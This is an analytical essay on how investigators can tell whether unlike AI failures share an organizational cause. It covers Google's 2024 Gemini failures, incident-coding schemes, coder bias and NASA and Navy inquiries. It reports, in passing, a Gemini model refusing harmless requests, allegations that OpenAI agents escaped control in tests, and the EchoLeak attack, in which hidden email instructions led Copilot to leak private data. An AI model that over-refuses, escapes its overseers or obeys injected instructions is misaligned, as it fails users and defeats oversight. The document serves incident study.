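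The attorney general makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If OpenAI gave him nothing more, the state had few internal records to support a claim about internal culture. OpenAI may have withheld records because they were damaging, but companies often resist subpoenas even when they have little to hide.

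Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Staff might ignore a warning because of a poor safety culture, or miss one because of inadequate monitoring. California doesn't have to establish which happened at the start of a lawsuit, but anyone deciding what to change at OpenAI needs to know.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed partly support this reply. If other labs lose control of their agents about as often in similar tests, the cause is probably not a culture specific to OpenAI. But Pusateri did not compare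 how often this happens at each lab, and a widespread practice can still be dangerous or illegal.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, restore money that people and organizations lost, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and its allegations were untested. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without deciding why they were weak, so even a judgment against the company might leave the organizational cause unsettled. The same is true of the lawsuit that the Florida Attorney General filed in June 2026, which accuses OpenAI of putting speed to market ahead of safety.

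### Three explanations of Gemini's pictures

People explained Gemini's flawed images in ways that call for opposite remedies. Those who blamed haste thought Google should have tested more before the launch. In March 2024, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at a hackathon that the company had "messed up" the image generator, mostly through "not thorough testing". His admission carries some weight because he had no obvious reason to embarrass Google. But he described inadequate testing, which can happen without haste.

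Others thought Google had been too cautious. In 2015, Google Photos tagged a Black programmer and his friend as "gorillas". Bloomberg reported that by 2018 Google had only blocked results for that word and a few related ones, without repairing the technology. A company with that history might worry so much about producing racist pictures that it would overcorrect. Raghavan's account fits this explanation fairly well, since he described both tuning for variety and a model that refused harmless requests. If caution was the cause, adding more reviewers with the same worry could make the next product worse.

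Technology analyst Ben Thompson blamed the company's culture in his February 2024 essay *Gemini and Google's Culture*. He had accused Google of timidity a few days earlier, but went further after seeing Gemini's political answers in text. He argued that Google should remove employees drawn to the company by its power to advance their politics, along with the managers who had let them do it, up to and including Pichai. Brin acknowledged at the hackathon that Google did not fully understand why its model leaned left in many cases, and said this was unintended. A political lean in a model's answers is weak evidence about its makers' motives, because it can also come from the training text or from the people who rate answers.

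These explanations overlap. A politically uniform team that was anxious about racism and short of time could have made all three mistakes. They would leave different traces in Google's files, however:

| Record | Too much haste | Too much caution | One-sided workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch reviews** | Reviewers skip steps or approve with checks unfinished | Reviewers press for more variety and more refusals | Reviewers see the historical pictures and find nothing wrong, or fear to object |
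| **Dated test results** | Planned tests of historical prompts never run | Many tests for too little variety, few for too much | Errors in one political direction noted and tolerated |
| **Requests for delay** | Staff ask for more time and managers refuse | Delays granted to reduce the risk of offense | Delays granted over one side's complaints and refused over the other's |

Employees' accounts from 2023 do not settle whether haste or caution caused the failures. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that they had orders not to get in the way of new AI tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cautious reviewers controlled the launches. But some product staff blamed Google's slowness on its public commitment to ethics. If the image team had used Gennai's lower bar for fairness, its pictures would probably have had too little variety, but users got too much. Perhaps the team hurried out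 a crude correction for bias, which would combine haste with caution, but without the dated test results this is a guess.

Which of these explanations is right affects whether the three failures of 2024 share a cause. Haste could also have contributed to the glue advice, and perhaps to the hostile message. Excessive caution could hardly have led Google to recommend glue on pizza, and the politics of its workforce have no apparent connection to that advice. A critic who favors the political explanation for the pictures should therefore expect the other failures to have separate causes.

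### How much each source can prove

| Source | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dated internal document** | The February 2023 message about Bard | What somebody knew and when | The people who decided may never have read it |
| **Sworn testimony** | Depositions that the ChatGPT lawsuits may produce | Who decided and the reasons they give under oath | Witnesses forget and protect themselves |
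| **Named witness** | Gennai on the approval of Bard | What a person with a known role saw or will admit | Loyalty, grievance or a new employer |
| **Anonymous staff** | The Post's three sources on GPT-4o | That some insiders objected | Readers cannot judge their role or motives |

A legal complaint ranks below all of these, because the plaintiff is only passing on other evidence or promising to produce it. The ranking is rough, since three anonymous testers who ran the evaluations may know more than a named executive who read a summary. Documents have the great advantage that nobody can later change what they contained before the failure, provided that readers see them whole. A reporter's quotation from a document is less direct evidence than the document itself.

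The subject of an insider's statement matters as much as its source. Jan Leike, who helped lead an OpenAI team working on the long-term control of AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that plaintiffs often quote. Leike was well placed and spoke under his own name, but he also complained that his team lacked computing power for its research, which is a different problem from rushed product tests. The *First Amended Complaint* also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. His statement is more relevant to the launch, although it describes a pattern and not a particular test that was cut.

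Critics who leave a company are an unrepresentative sample of its staff. People who resign over safety are likely to be among the most worried, and some go on to work for competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic. The silence of those who stay does not prove they are content. Some employees at Google told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile and that the company had restricted the internal forums where they used to voice doubts.

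Lawsuits add another kind of selection. Plaintiffs' lawyers may search terabytes of records, and they will quote whatever helps their clients. If one internal message in 100,000 sounds reckless out of context, a careful company with ten million messages would have about a hundred of them, enough for an alarming complaint. The company's lawyers also quote selectively, so a reader should want to see the whole exchange, including any reply from a manager and what happened next.

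Evidence from launches that went well is the hardest to find. Reporters have no reason to publish an old message begging Google not to release a product that turned out fine, and nobody sues over such a product. Yet at a company with tens of thousands of employees, somebody probably objects to nearly every major launch. Suppose staff raised serious objections before 90% of the launches that failed and 60% of those that succeeded. An objection would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, far below the 8 for a refused request to delay in the earlier example. Refusals may also be common before successful launches, in which case 8 is too high.

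A court or regulator with access to the files could check whether pressure contributed to the failures by choosing several launches from the same company and year, including some without public failures, and requesting the same records for each. If Google's managers refused delays before the image tool and AI Overviews but usually granted them for other launches, the refusals would be strong evidence that it contributed to both failures. The evidence would be much weaker if they refused just as often before launches that went well.

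## Coding failures for causes, and how judgment goes wrong

Even if a court obtained the same records for every Google launch, someone would still have to put thousands of pages into a form that allows launches to be compared. Safety analysts usually do this by coding, which means applying one list of causes to every incident and counting which causes recur, much as the US nuclear regulator does with its inspection findings. Suppose coders marked "too little time for testing" on eight of ten failed launches and two of ten successful ones. This would be good evidence that short schedules contributed to the failures, unless the coders had only news stories to work from, or called a schedule short because they knew how the launch had turned out.

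### The four levels of HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for aviation accidents, drawing on James Reason's theory of latent conditions. It has 19 categories on four levels. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, tested it on short statements of causes from accident reports in several industries. The examples below come from those statements.

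| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe acts** | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | A security officer missed a scheduled check |
| **Preconditions for unsafe acts** | Physical and technological environment; mental state; physiological state; physical or mental limitations; communication and planning; fitness for duty | A shift supervisor was mentally tired after two shifts |
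| **Unsafe supervision** | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | A manager gave new employees no guidance before they used machinery |
| **Organizational influences** | Resource management; organizational climate; organizational process | A wastewater plant tested its water less often because of budget cuts |

An analyst starts with the act closest to the accident and asks, level by level, what made it more likely. A diagram in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Human Factors Checklist Provides Tool for Accident/Incident Investigation* (2001) labels unsafe acts "active failures" and everything above them "latent failures". At an AI company, a tester who forgets a check has made a skill-based error. A manager who allows three days for tests that take two weeks has planned an inappropriate operation. A company whose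 procedures never require the tests has a faulty organizational process.

Shappell, replying to a critical letter by Burnham (2017), explained that analysts typically use HFACS after an investigation, to sort causes that the investigators have already identified. If the investigators never asked about the schedule, the coder has nothing to enter about it, and someone who reads only the totals may conclude that the schedule was fine.

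### Lists of causes for AI failures

The AI Incident Database hosts a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know, as described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. A coder first records what the system was for, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news. The coder then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and technical causes. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". For technical causes, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as having "almost certainly" contributed and "potential" as having "probably" contributed.

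Pittaras and McGregor reported that 51% of the labels on their first 41 incidents were only "potential". That figure includes labels for the systems' goals, which are easy to identify. If every goal label was "known", about 61% of the labels for technologies and causes were "potential".

Looking up earlier incidents is sensible when a news story has few details, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. Suppose one coder guesses that a chatbot failed because of a limited dataset, and the next person who codes a chatbot sees that guess and may repeat it. After ten such incidents the cause seems to recur, although much of the recurrence came from coders following one another. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to all of its incidents, so the totals cover only some of the records, which already depend on what the press covers.

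The scheme lists only technical causes, too. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that safe design also requires organizational processes, and planned to add other perspectives later.

*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed having language models read incident reports and infer possible causes using fault trees, which put the failure at the top and branch downward into the events that could have produced it. A tree for Google's rocks answer might say that the ranking system had to find a joke page, the model had to treat it as fact, and any filters had to let the answer through. Mylius suggested the method as a way to collect causes from many past incidents, provided that users keep its shortcomings in mind. A model can draft hundreds of trees in an afternoon, but if the articles it reads include speculation that a company was in a hurry, haste will probably appear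 in the tree as if it were a finding.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, begin from the records that an investigator would need. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data or a badly written system prompt; contextual factors, such as a vague request or a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misinterpreting information. They mean the last type as a description of faulty behavior, without assuming that a model thinks as people do. To decide which factors contributed to an incident, an investigator needs:

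- **Activity logs** of everything the agent received and did, including its written reasoning.
- **System documentation and access**, including the exact version, a log of recent changes and the results of evaluations. For severe incidents, this may extend to the model itself, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.
- **Tool information**, such as what the agent's browser or accounts allowed it to do and which errors occurred.

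Some of these records are kept only briefly, or not at all. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. From public facts alone, they could tell that Copilot's safeguards had missed the malicious text, but not how those safeguards worked. Copilot might have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or it might have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway, and each fault would need a different repair.

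The framework takes HFACS as a precedent but has no counterpart to its top two levels. The framework's list of records also omits schedules, launch approvals and messages between staff. An investigator who obtained everything on the list could reconstruct what an agent did, and might find an evaluation gap in the test results, but would learn little about release pressure.

### Coding Google's failures

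Public accounts are detailed enough to code some of the technical causes of Google's failures in 2024. The list by Ezell and colleagues includes "lack of existing information about a relevant topic", which fits the rocks answer, and "misinterpretation of information", which fits the glue answer. The pictures are harder to code, because the "tuning" that Raghavan described could mean feedback during training or the system prompt. The hostile message has no published cause, so it can't be coded.

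The organizational causes are much less well documented. The top two levels of HFACS contain seven categories, so three failures give 21 cells. In the table below, "known" means a company insider has publicly described this cause for this product. "Guess" means the evidence comes from another product, a critic, or the failure itself.

| HFACS category | Images of people | AI Overviews | Hostile message |
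|---|---|---|---|
| **Inadequate supervision** | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| **Planned inappropriate operations** | Guess: too little time | Guess: too little time | Guess: too little time |
| **Failure to correct a known problem** | Empty | Guess: glue advice persisted for weeks | Empty |
| **Supervisory violations** | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| **Resource management** | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| **Organizational climate** | Guess: excessive caution or one-sided politics | Guess: tolerance of faults after the "code red" | Empty |
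| **Organizational process** | Known: testing was not thorough | Guess: test queries left out rare questions | Empty |

Thirteen cells are empty, seven contain guesses, and one is known. The known cell relies on Sergey Brin's admission that testing of the image generator fell short, though he did not explain why. The cell for the persistent glue advice is a guess because Google's slowness to remove the advice can explain why it was repeated, but not why it first appeared.

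The entries for "planned inappropriate operations" in all three columns repeat a single guess, based on employees' accounts of Bard in 2023 and a general belief that AI companies hurry. A count of recurring causes would still rank it first, because it appears in every column. Coding can therefore make weak evidence look stronger by making one guess look like three observations.

The empty cells do not rule out those causes at Google either. For instance, nobody has published anything about how many people tested AI Overviews, so the resources cell would be empty whether Google assigned five testers or five hundred.

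### How far coders agree

Another coder might fill in that table differently. To measure such disagreement, Ergai asked 125 trained safety professionals to assign 95 statements to HFACS categories. On average, they agreed about the level 84.8% of the time and about the category 68.7% of the time. Researchers often correct for chance agreement with kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Ergai found a kappa of 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories.

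| Level | Kappa for the level | Least consistent category | Most consistent category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Decision errors, 0.46 | Routine violations, 0.76 |
| Preconditions | 0.80 | Physiological state, 0.63 | Physical environment, 0.82 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Planned inappropriate operations, 0.49 | Failure to correct a known problem, 0.82 |
| Organizational influences | 0.80 | Resource management, 0.62 | Organizational climate, 0.80 |

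Coding was least consistent at the supervision level, where three of the four categories were among the five that Ergai judged too unreliable. When a statement described a workshop supervisor who always criticized his employees' work, about 58% of the coders called it inadequate supervision, while 26% assigned it to the organizational climate. Critics of AI companies face the same choice between supervision and climate when a manager refuses a delay.

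Ergai's task was also easier than most real coding. Someone had already extracted each cause and written it as a sentence, which often identified who was at fault, such as "the supervisor" or "the company". Coders of whole accident reports have to find the causes first.

*HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) tested a harder task, coding accidents with the 147 detailed subcodes that the US military's version of HFACS adds. 123 naval aviators on an aviation safety course used the subcodes to code one of two real accidents. Only seven subcodes were chosen by at least half the coders for the airplane accident, and only ten for the helicopter accident. Two experienced specialists had chosen 21 subcodes for the airplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six and nine of these, respectively.

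The subcode closest to release pressure covers a culture that allows unsafe mission demands or pressure. The coders had all read the same account of the helicopter accident and taken the same course, but only 68% selected this subcode. For the airplane accident, the specialists assigned a subcode for organizational values and culture, but only 22% of the aviators did.

Overall agreement can look good in such a study because coders easily agree on what is irrelevant. Suppose two coders each select ten of the 147 subcodes and have only three in common. Both also reject 130, so their overall agreement is 133/147, or 90%, even though they share only three of the 17 causes that either found. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, found a similar pattern among 22 military officers. The mean kappa was a respectable 0.75, yet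 on average at least half the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the subcodes that anyone selected.

Experts disagree about what these results mean for HFACS. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham, who worked at the US Air Force's safety center, objected that the review had counted O'Connor's studies as favorable because of their overall scores. He added that in 2015 the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version of HFACS was unreliable. Shappell replied that the military had added the subcodes itself and should have cut their number instead of abandoning the framework.

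Shappell is defending his own invention, but Ergai's results support the distinction between broad levels and fine subcodes. Unfortunately, the fine subcodes are the useful ones in a case like Gemini's pictures, where haste and excessive caution call for opposite remedies.

### Whether minor and serious events share causes

Serious failures are rare, so an analyst may want to include minor ones to get a larger sample. This works only if minor and serious failures have similar causes, an idea known as the common cause hypothesis. "Common" here means shared by minor and serious events, and the hypothesis does not imply that one condition produced any particular cluster. Linda Wright's thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that earlier researchers had confused whether the causes are similar with how many minor events occur for each serious one. A company could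 have 300 near misses for every fatal accident even if the two had unrelated causes.

*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one British railway company. The year before, Wright and van der Schaaf had published a test on UK railway data that coded events causing injury or death, events causing only damage, and near misses. Only three of the 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency among these groups, which they considered qualified support for the hypothesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) then found the same pattern of causes for accidents and near misses on Dutch railways, using cases in which trains had passed stop signals.

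These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from close calls. However, a test can miss a real difference if there were too few events or if they were coded inconsistently. The Dutch comparison also covered only one kind of event. By analogy, Google's mildly wrong search answers may help explain its dangerous ones, but they are much less useful for explaining a faulty image generator.

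### Hindsight, outcomes and streaks

Coders can also agree with one another because they share a bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated one such bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome, while each of the other groups read that a different one of the four had occurred. On average, students who did not learn the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

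Fischhoff's students also judged different facts in the passage to be relevant depending on the ending they had read. Similarly, someone who has seen Gemini's soldiers will find it obvious that Google should have tried historical prompts, but before the launch that test was one of thousands of possible ones. The effect is moderate in most experiments. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

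Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision higher when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although everything known beforehand was identical. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

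Baron and Hershey gave their students all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Critics of Google don't have all the information its managers had, so they can reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence that the managers overlooked or ignored something. But they would be wrong to count the result twice, first as a reason to suspect carelessness and then as proof of it.

People also see streaks where there are none. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky, in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), showed 100 fans several sequences of 21 hits and misses. In one, hits and misses alternated about as often as they would by chance, but 62% of the fans called it streak shooting and 32% called it chance. They thought sequences looked random when hits and misses alternated more often than they would by chance. Anyone with the same intuition will be too suspicious of three failures in ten months.

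But the same paper was too quick to dismiss streaks altogether. It analyzed real shots and concluded that players were no more likely to score after a run of hits. Miller and Sanjurjo showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018) that this method had a hidden bias. If many people each toss a fair coin three times, and each works out what share of their heads were followed by another head, the average share is 5/12, not 1/2. (People who throw no head in the first two tosses have nothing to count.) So a player whose success rate after hits equals his usual rate is doing better than chance would predict. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias, they found evidence of real streaks in the original shooting experiment. The correction doesn't change the finding that fans misjudged the random sequence.

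### The model behind the list

The list of causes itself can bias coders. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight assumed "complex linear" models, in which several causes combine along a path that leads to the accident. They concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect its model, and that organizations then tend to fix the specific problems on the resulting list. Their evidence for this effect is indirect, because they did not have several teams investigate the same accident with different manuals.

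HFACS, for example, has four categories for supervisors and none for competitors. A coder who believed that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed Google to lower its standards would have to record this as a fault in Google's organizational climate or processes. After a hundred such cases, the totals would make it look as if the industry's troubles all began inside individual companies, because coders had no way to record an outside cause.

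### Ways to code more fairly

Hiding the outcome from coders is the remedy with the best experimental support. Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling them to ignore it isn't enough. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anesthesiologists cases that were identical except that the injury was either temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points, even though the reviewers were experienced professionals.

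Someone studying an AI company could collect the launch reviews of several products, remove everything dated after the launch, and disguise the products and the company. The disguise may fail for famous cases, since most coders would recognize an image generator that draws varied groups of people. When coders know the outcome, asking them how the launch might have gone well helps. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that explaining how a different result could have happened reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

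Choosing the categories beforehand stops an analyst from inventing one that happens to fit, such as "failures after ordinary requests" for Google. The people who write the list should preferably not have seen the failures. They should also keep it short, given O'Connor's results with 147 subcodes, and include an "other" category for causes missing from their model of accidents. Researchers know less about how much choosing categories beforehand improves the conclusions than about how much hiding outcomes does.

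Having two people code independently shows how much the result depends on the coder, and Cohen and colleagues found higher agreement in studies with more training. But coders who agree can still be wrong. In O'Connor's airplane accident, the specialists identified a routine or widespread violation of the rules, and 86% of the aviators left it out. Any two of those aviators would probably have agreed with each other. Similarly, if two coders have read the same articles about Google's haste, their agreement may only reflect what they read, even if they code separately.

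Control cases are successful launches that the coders examine in the same way, as NASA investigators have done with successful projects. They show whether short schedules are just as common before successes, and they also expose a coder's habits. A coder who sees haste everywhere will mark it on the successful launches too, provided the coder doesn't know which ones succeeded.

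## Inquiries that compared several failures in other industries

NASA lost an orbiter at Mars on 23 September 1999, then a lander and two small probes on 3 December. NASA's administrator asked a team from government, industry and universities to examine these failures alongside three recent successes. Most inquiries examine only failures, but here the successes could serve as control cases, which makes the *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) unusually useful for judging when unlike failures share an organizational cause.

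### Three ways to lose a mission

NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) covers an orbiter, a lander and a technology test that failed, and one of each that succeeded. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, managed all six missions. According to the report, the team held formal reviews at JPL, NASA headquarters and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor for the lost orbiter and lander, and then questioned managers, engineers and scientists in smaller meetings.

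Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low because Lockheed Martin's software gave the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, while the navigators read the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit in the specification. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that this made the effects appear too small by a factor of 4.45. The errors added up over nine months, and the spacecraft came within about 57 km of the planet, but it needed to stay at least 80 km away to survive. Staff had noticed since the spring that different estimates of the orbiter's path disagreed, but they never resolved the discrepancy.

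Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software switched off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. Sensors in the legs could send a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software would have treated it as a landing. The system test did not reveal this because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators inferred the cause from tests on Earth.

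Nobody has established why the two Deep Space 2 probes failed. They traveled with the lander and were supposed to hit the ground at about 200 meters per second. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists four plausible causes. The project had planned an impact test of a complete, powered probe but dropped it midway, partly because of the schedule, and senior managers at JPL and NASA agreed. Release pressure should leave records like this one. But because the cause of the failure is unknown, nobody can say whether the missing test would have caught it.

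NASA had tried to learn from the orbiter's failure before the lander arrived. The investigators recommended checking the lander's units of measurement, training its navigators and adding experienced staff. More than 50 senior JPL experts also drew up a fault tree for the landing. JPL reports that the tree included the false touchdown signal, but that the experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described the software and its testing. They had considered the fault but wrongly accepted that it was not a problem, which is a different weakness from overlooking it.

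### What the failures had in common

The team compared the missions on several factors, including margins (the reserves of money, time and weight that let a project absorb problems) and JPL's institutional expertise (the knowledge of specialists outside the project).

| Mission | Outcome | Margins | Project manager | Testing and other checks | Institutional expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mars Global Surveyor** | Success | Adequate | Experienced | Thorough | Used well |
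| **Pathfinder** | Success | Adequate | Experienced | Thorough | Used well, with help from other laboratories |
| **Deep Space 1** | Success | Inadequate until a delay and a cut in scope | Inexperienced, with senior help | Mixed | Used to some degree |
| **Mars Climate Orbiter** | Failure | Inadequate | Inexperienced, with too little senior help | Inadequate software tests | Used much less than usual |
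| **Mars Polar Lander** | Failure | Inadequate | Inexperienced, with too little senior help | Faulty test not repeated | Used much less than usual |
| **Deep Space 2** | Failure | Inadequate | Inexperienced, with too little senior help | Inadequate | Used inconsistently |

JPL managed the lost orbiter and lander as a single project, Mars '98. The team's most specific finding was that the project was underfunded by at least 30%, even after allowing for savings from building two spacecraft together. Developing both spacecraft cost $188 million in 1999 dollars. Pathfinder alone had cost $196 million and carried about a third as much science.

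The team's cost breakdown indicates that the shortage fell on project management, mission engineering and preparation for operations. Mars '98 spent $11 million on these, compared with Pathfinder's $21 million. It spent more than Pathfinder on scientific instruments, $37 million compared with $14 million. According to JPL, records show that much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and that many key technical areas each depended on one person. An underfunded project is more likely to fail to repeat a faulty test, although a well-funded one could make the same mistake.

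NASA describes a misunderstanding between headquarters and JPL, not a simple decision to underfund the project. Headquarters set objectives and limits, and JPL's managers took them as orders that allowed no increase in cost. The managers wanted to please their customer, so they expressed support instead of listing the risks, and headquarters thought they agreed that the plan was feasible. Lockheed Martin added to the problem with an aggressively low bid.

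The Mars '98 budget cannot explain the failure of Deep Space 2, which belonged to a different program. In all three failures, an inexperienced project manager had too little help from senior management. Within three years, JPL had gone from running one to four flight projects at a time to running 10 to 15, while experienced managers were retiring. If the three failures had one common cause, this lack of experience and support is the best candidate.

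It also makes an organizational cause harder to distinguish from greater exposure. More projects bring more failures anyway, but if the same few experts must supervise all 15, each project also becomes riskier. A company that triples its AI launches without enlarging its review team would have both problems, and nobody could tell them apart from the number of failures per year alone.

### What the successes rule out

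NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy of the 1990s, which called for flying smaller and less expensive spacecraft more often, cannot explain why some of the missions failed and others did not. Pathfinder and Deep Space 1 followed the policy and succeeded, and Mars Global Surveyor followed it in part. Someone who knew only about the losses might have blamed the policy. The outcomes may have differed because of how each project applied it, since NASA had never defined the policy and each manager interpreted it differently.

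The successes weaken other simple explanations too. Launch opportunities for Mars last about a month and come 26 months apart, but Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor met their launch dates and succeeded, so a fixed deadline was not enough to cause a failure. Pathfinder also succeeded with a mostly inexperienced staff, though its manager was experienced. Deep Space 1 demonstrated 12 new technologies, which suggests that new technology alone was not enough to cause a failure. The team went further and stated that new technology had caused none of the failures, but it could not have known this about Deep Space 2, which was testing ten advanced technologies when it disappeared for unknown reasons.

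A condition that all the missions shared may have made every one riskier. Half of them failed, and the comparison cannot show how many would have failed under NASA's older, more expensive approach. The team recommended keeping the policy partly because NASA could not otherwise afford its plans, which is a reasonable argument but not evidence that the policy was safe. Constant release pressure at Google would be just as hard to assess by comparing its products.

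Deep Space 1 is the most informative mission because it started out looking like a failure. It had an inexperienced manager, inadequate margins and a difficult development. Then JPL delayed the launch by several months and dropped some requirements, and senior managers stepped in to help. The team thought the risk would have been excessive without the extra time and smaller scope. This suggests that a troubled project can recover if somebody relieves the pressure, but the changes came together, so we can't tell from one mission which mattered most.

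JPL could delay Deep Space 1 because the mission's purpose was to test technology, and it did not have to reach a planet during a particular month. Most AI launches can be delayed too. A company may dislike letting a rival go first, but it does not have to wait 26 months for its next chance, as a Mars mission does if it misses its launch window.

### How much six missions can prove

The team listed nine reasons for Mars Global Surveyor's success, but comparing a few missions on many factors can turn up some that match the outcomes by luck. If a factor applies to three of the six missions at random, it has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three failures exactly. With ten unrelated factors like this, the chance of at least one exact match is about 40%. Two of the three failures belonged to Mars '98, which was one project with one manager, one budget and one main contractor. Counting it once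 leaves two failures among five projects. Ten unrelated factors that each apply to two of the five would then have about a 65% chance of producing at least one exact match.

The Deep Space 2 probes also shared a cruise stage with the Mars '98 lander, so a fault in that stage could in principle have destroyed all of them. JPL had little doubt that the engines caused the lander's loss, but it could not rule out every other explanation.

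The reviewers also knew which missions had failed. Hindsight can hardly have affected the budget figures or overtime records, which existed before the losses, but it could easily have affected whether the reviewers called a test program thorough or inadequate. They described Deep Space 1's practices as "mixed", and might have described the same practices more harshly if the spacecraft had failed. A damaged part on one of Mars Global Surveyor's solar panels delayed its mission. With slightly worse luck, that mission might have failed too, and the reviewers might have been explaining what was wrong with the project.

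The case for underfunding therefore depends on evidence beyond the match in the table. The team could express the shortage in dollars, and JPL had records of how the staff coped. Together, these make it plausible that too few people were checking one another's work. Testing whether tight schedules cause failures in general requires far more missions, so statistical studies of spacecraft are better suited to that question.

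A second NASA inquiry from the same month, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000), tabulated themes that recurred in eight investigations and studies of space projects. Reviews, risk management and testing each appeared in six of them. The investigators had also heard presentations about successful projects, including Pathfinder, but left them out of the table. Without these control cases, a reader cannot tell whether weak reviews were any less common among the successes.

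Cost and schedule appeared in only two of the eight, and the column for Mars Climate Orbiter left them blank. The entries in that column came mostly from the 1999 report, which was meant to help the Polar Lander land safely. By then it was too late to fix the lander's development budget, so the investigators concentrated on staffing, training and software checks. A count of recurring themes therefore missed what the other team considered the dominant problem of Mars '98.

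### Ship accidents in the Pacific

In 2017, US Navy ships had three collisions and ran aground once in the western Pacific. Two of the collisions killed a total of 17 sailors. The Navy investigated each accident separately, then gave a team of officers, civilian mariners, academics and others 60 days to look for wider causes. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that the crews had failed to follow safe navigational practices. In all four cases, it also found decisions at headquarters that reflected a "can do" attitude and an unrecognized build-up of risk.

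Part of the shared cause therefore lay above the level of any one ship. The number of missions had grown while the fleet had shrunk, and commanders made time for the missions by accepting gaps in training and maintenance. As ships kept completing their missions, accepting those gaps seemed to have been the right decision. Diane Vaughan described the same process at NASA before the Challenger accident.

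The diagnosis is plausible, but the review team could not easily have reached a different one. The memorandum that ordered the review already described the accidents as "part of a disturbing trend", according to the U.S. Navy. The team then found weaknesses in all seven areas it examined, from training to facilities. A careful inspection of a fleet without collisions might have done the same. The review analyzes past accidents, but no chapter compares the four ships with similar ones that sailed the same waters safely.

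The Navy commissioned a second, 90-day review of conditions over the previous 30 years. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017) describes the second team's judgments as independent of the first team's. However, the second team had considered the first team's findings, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that worked in isolation.

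### Missile parts in Taiwan

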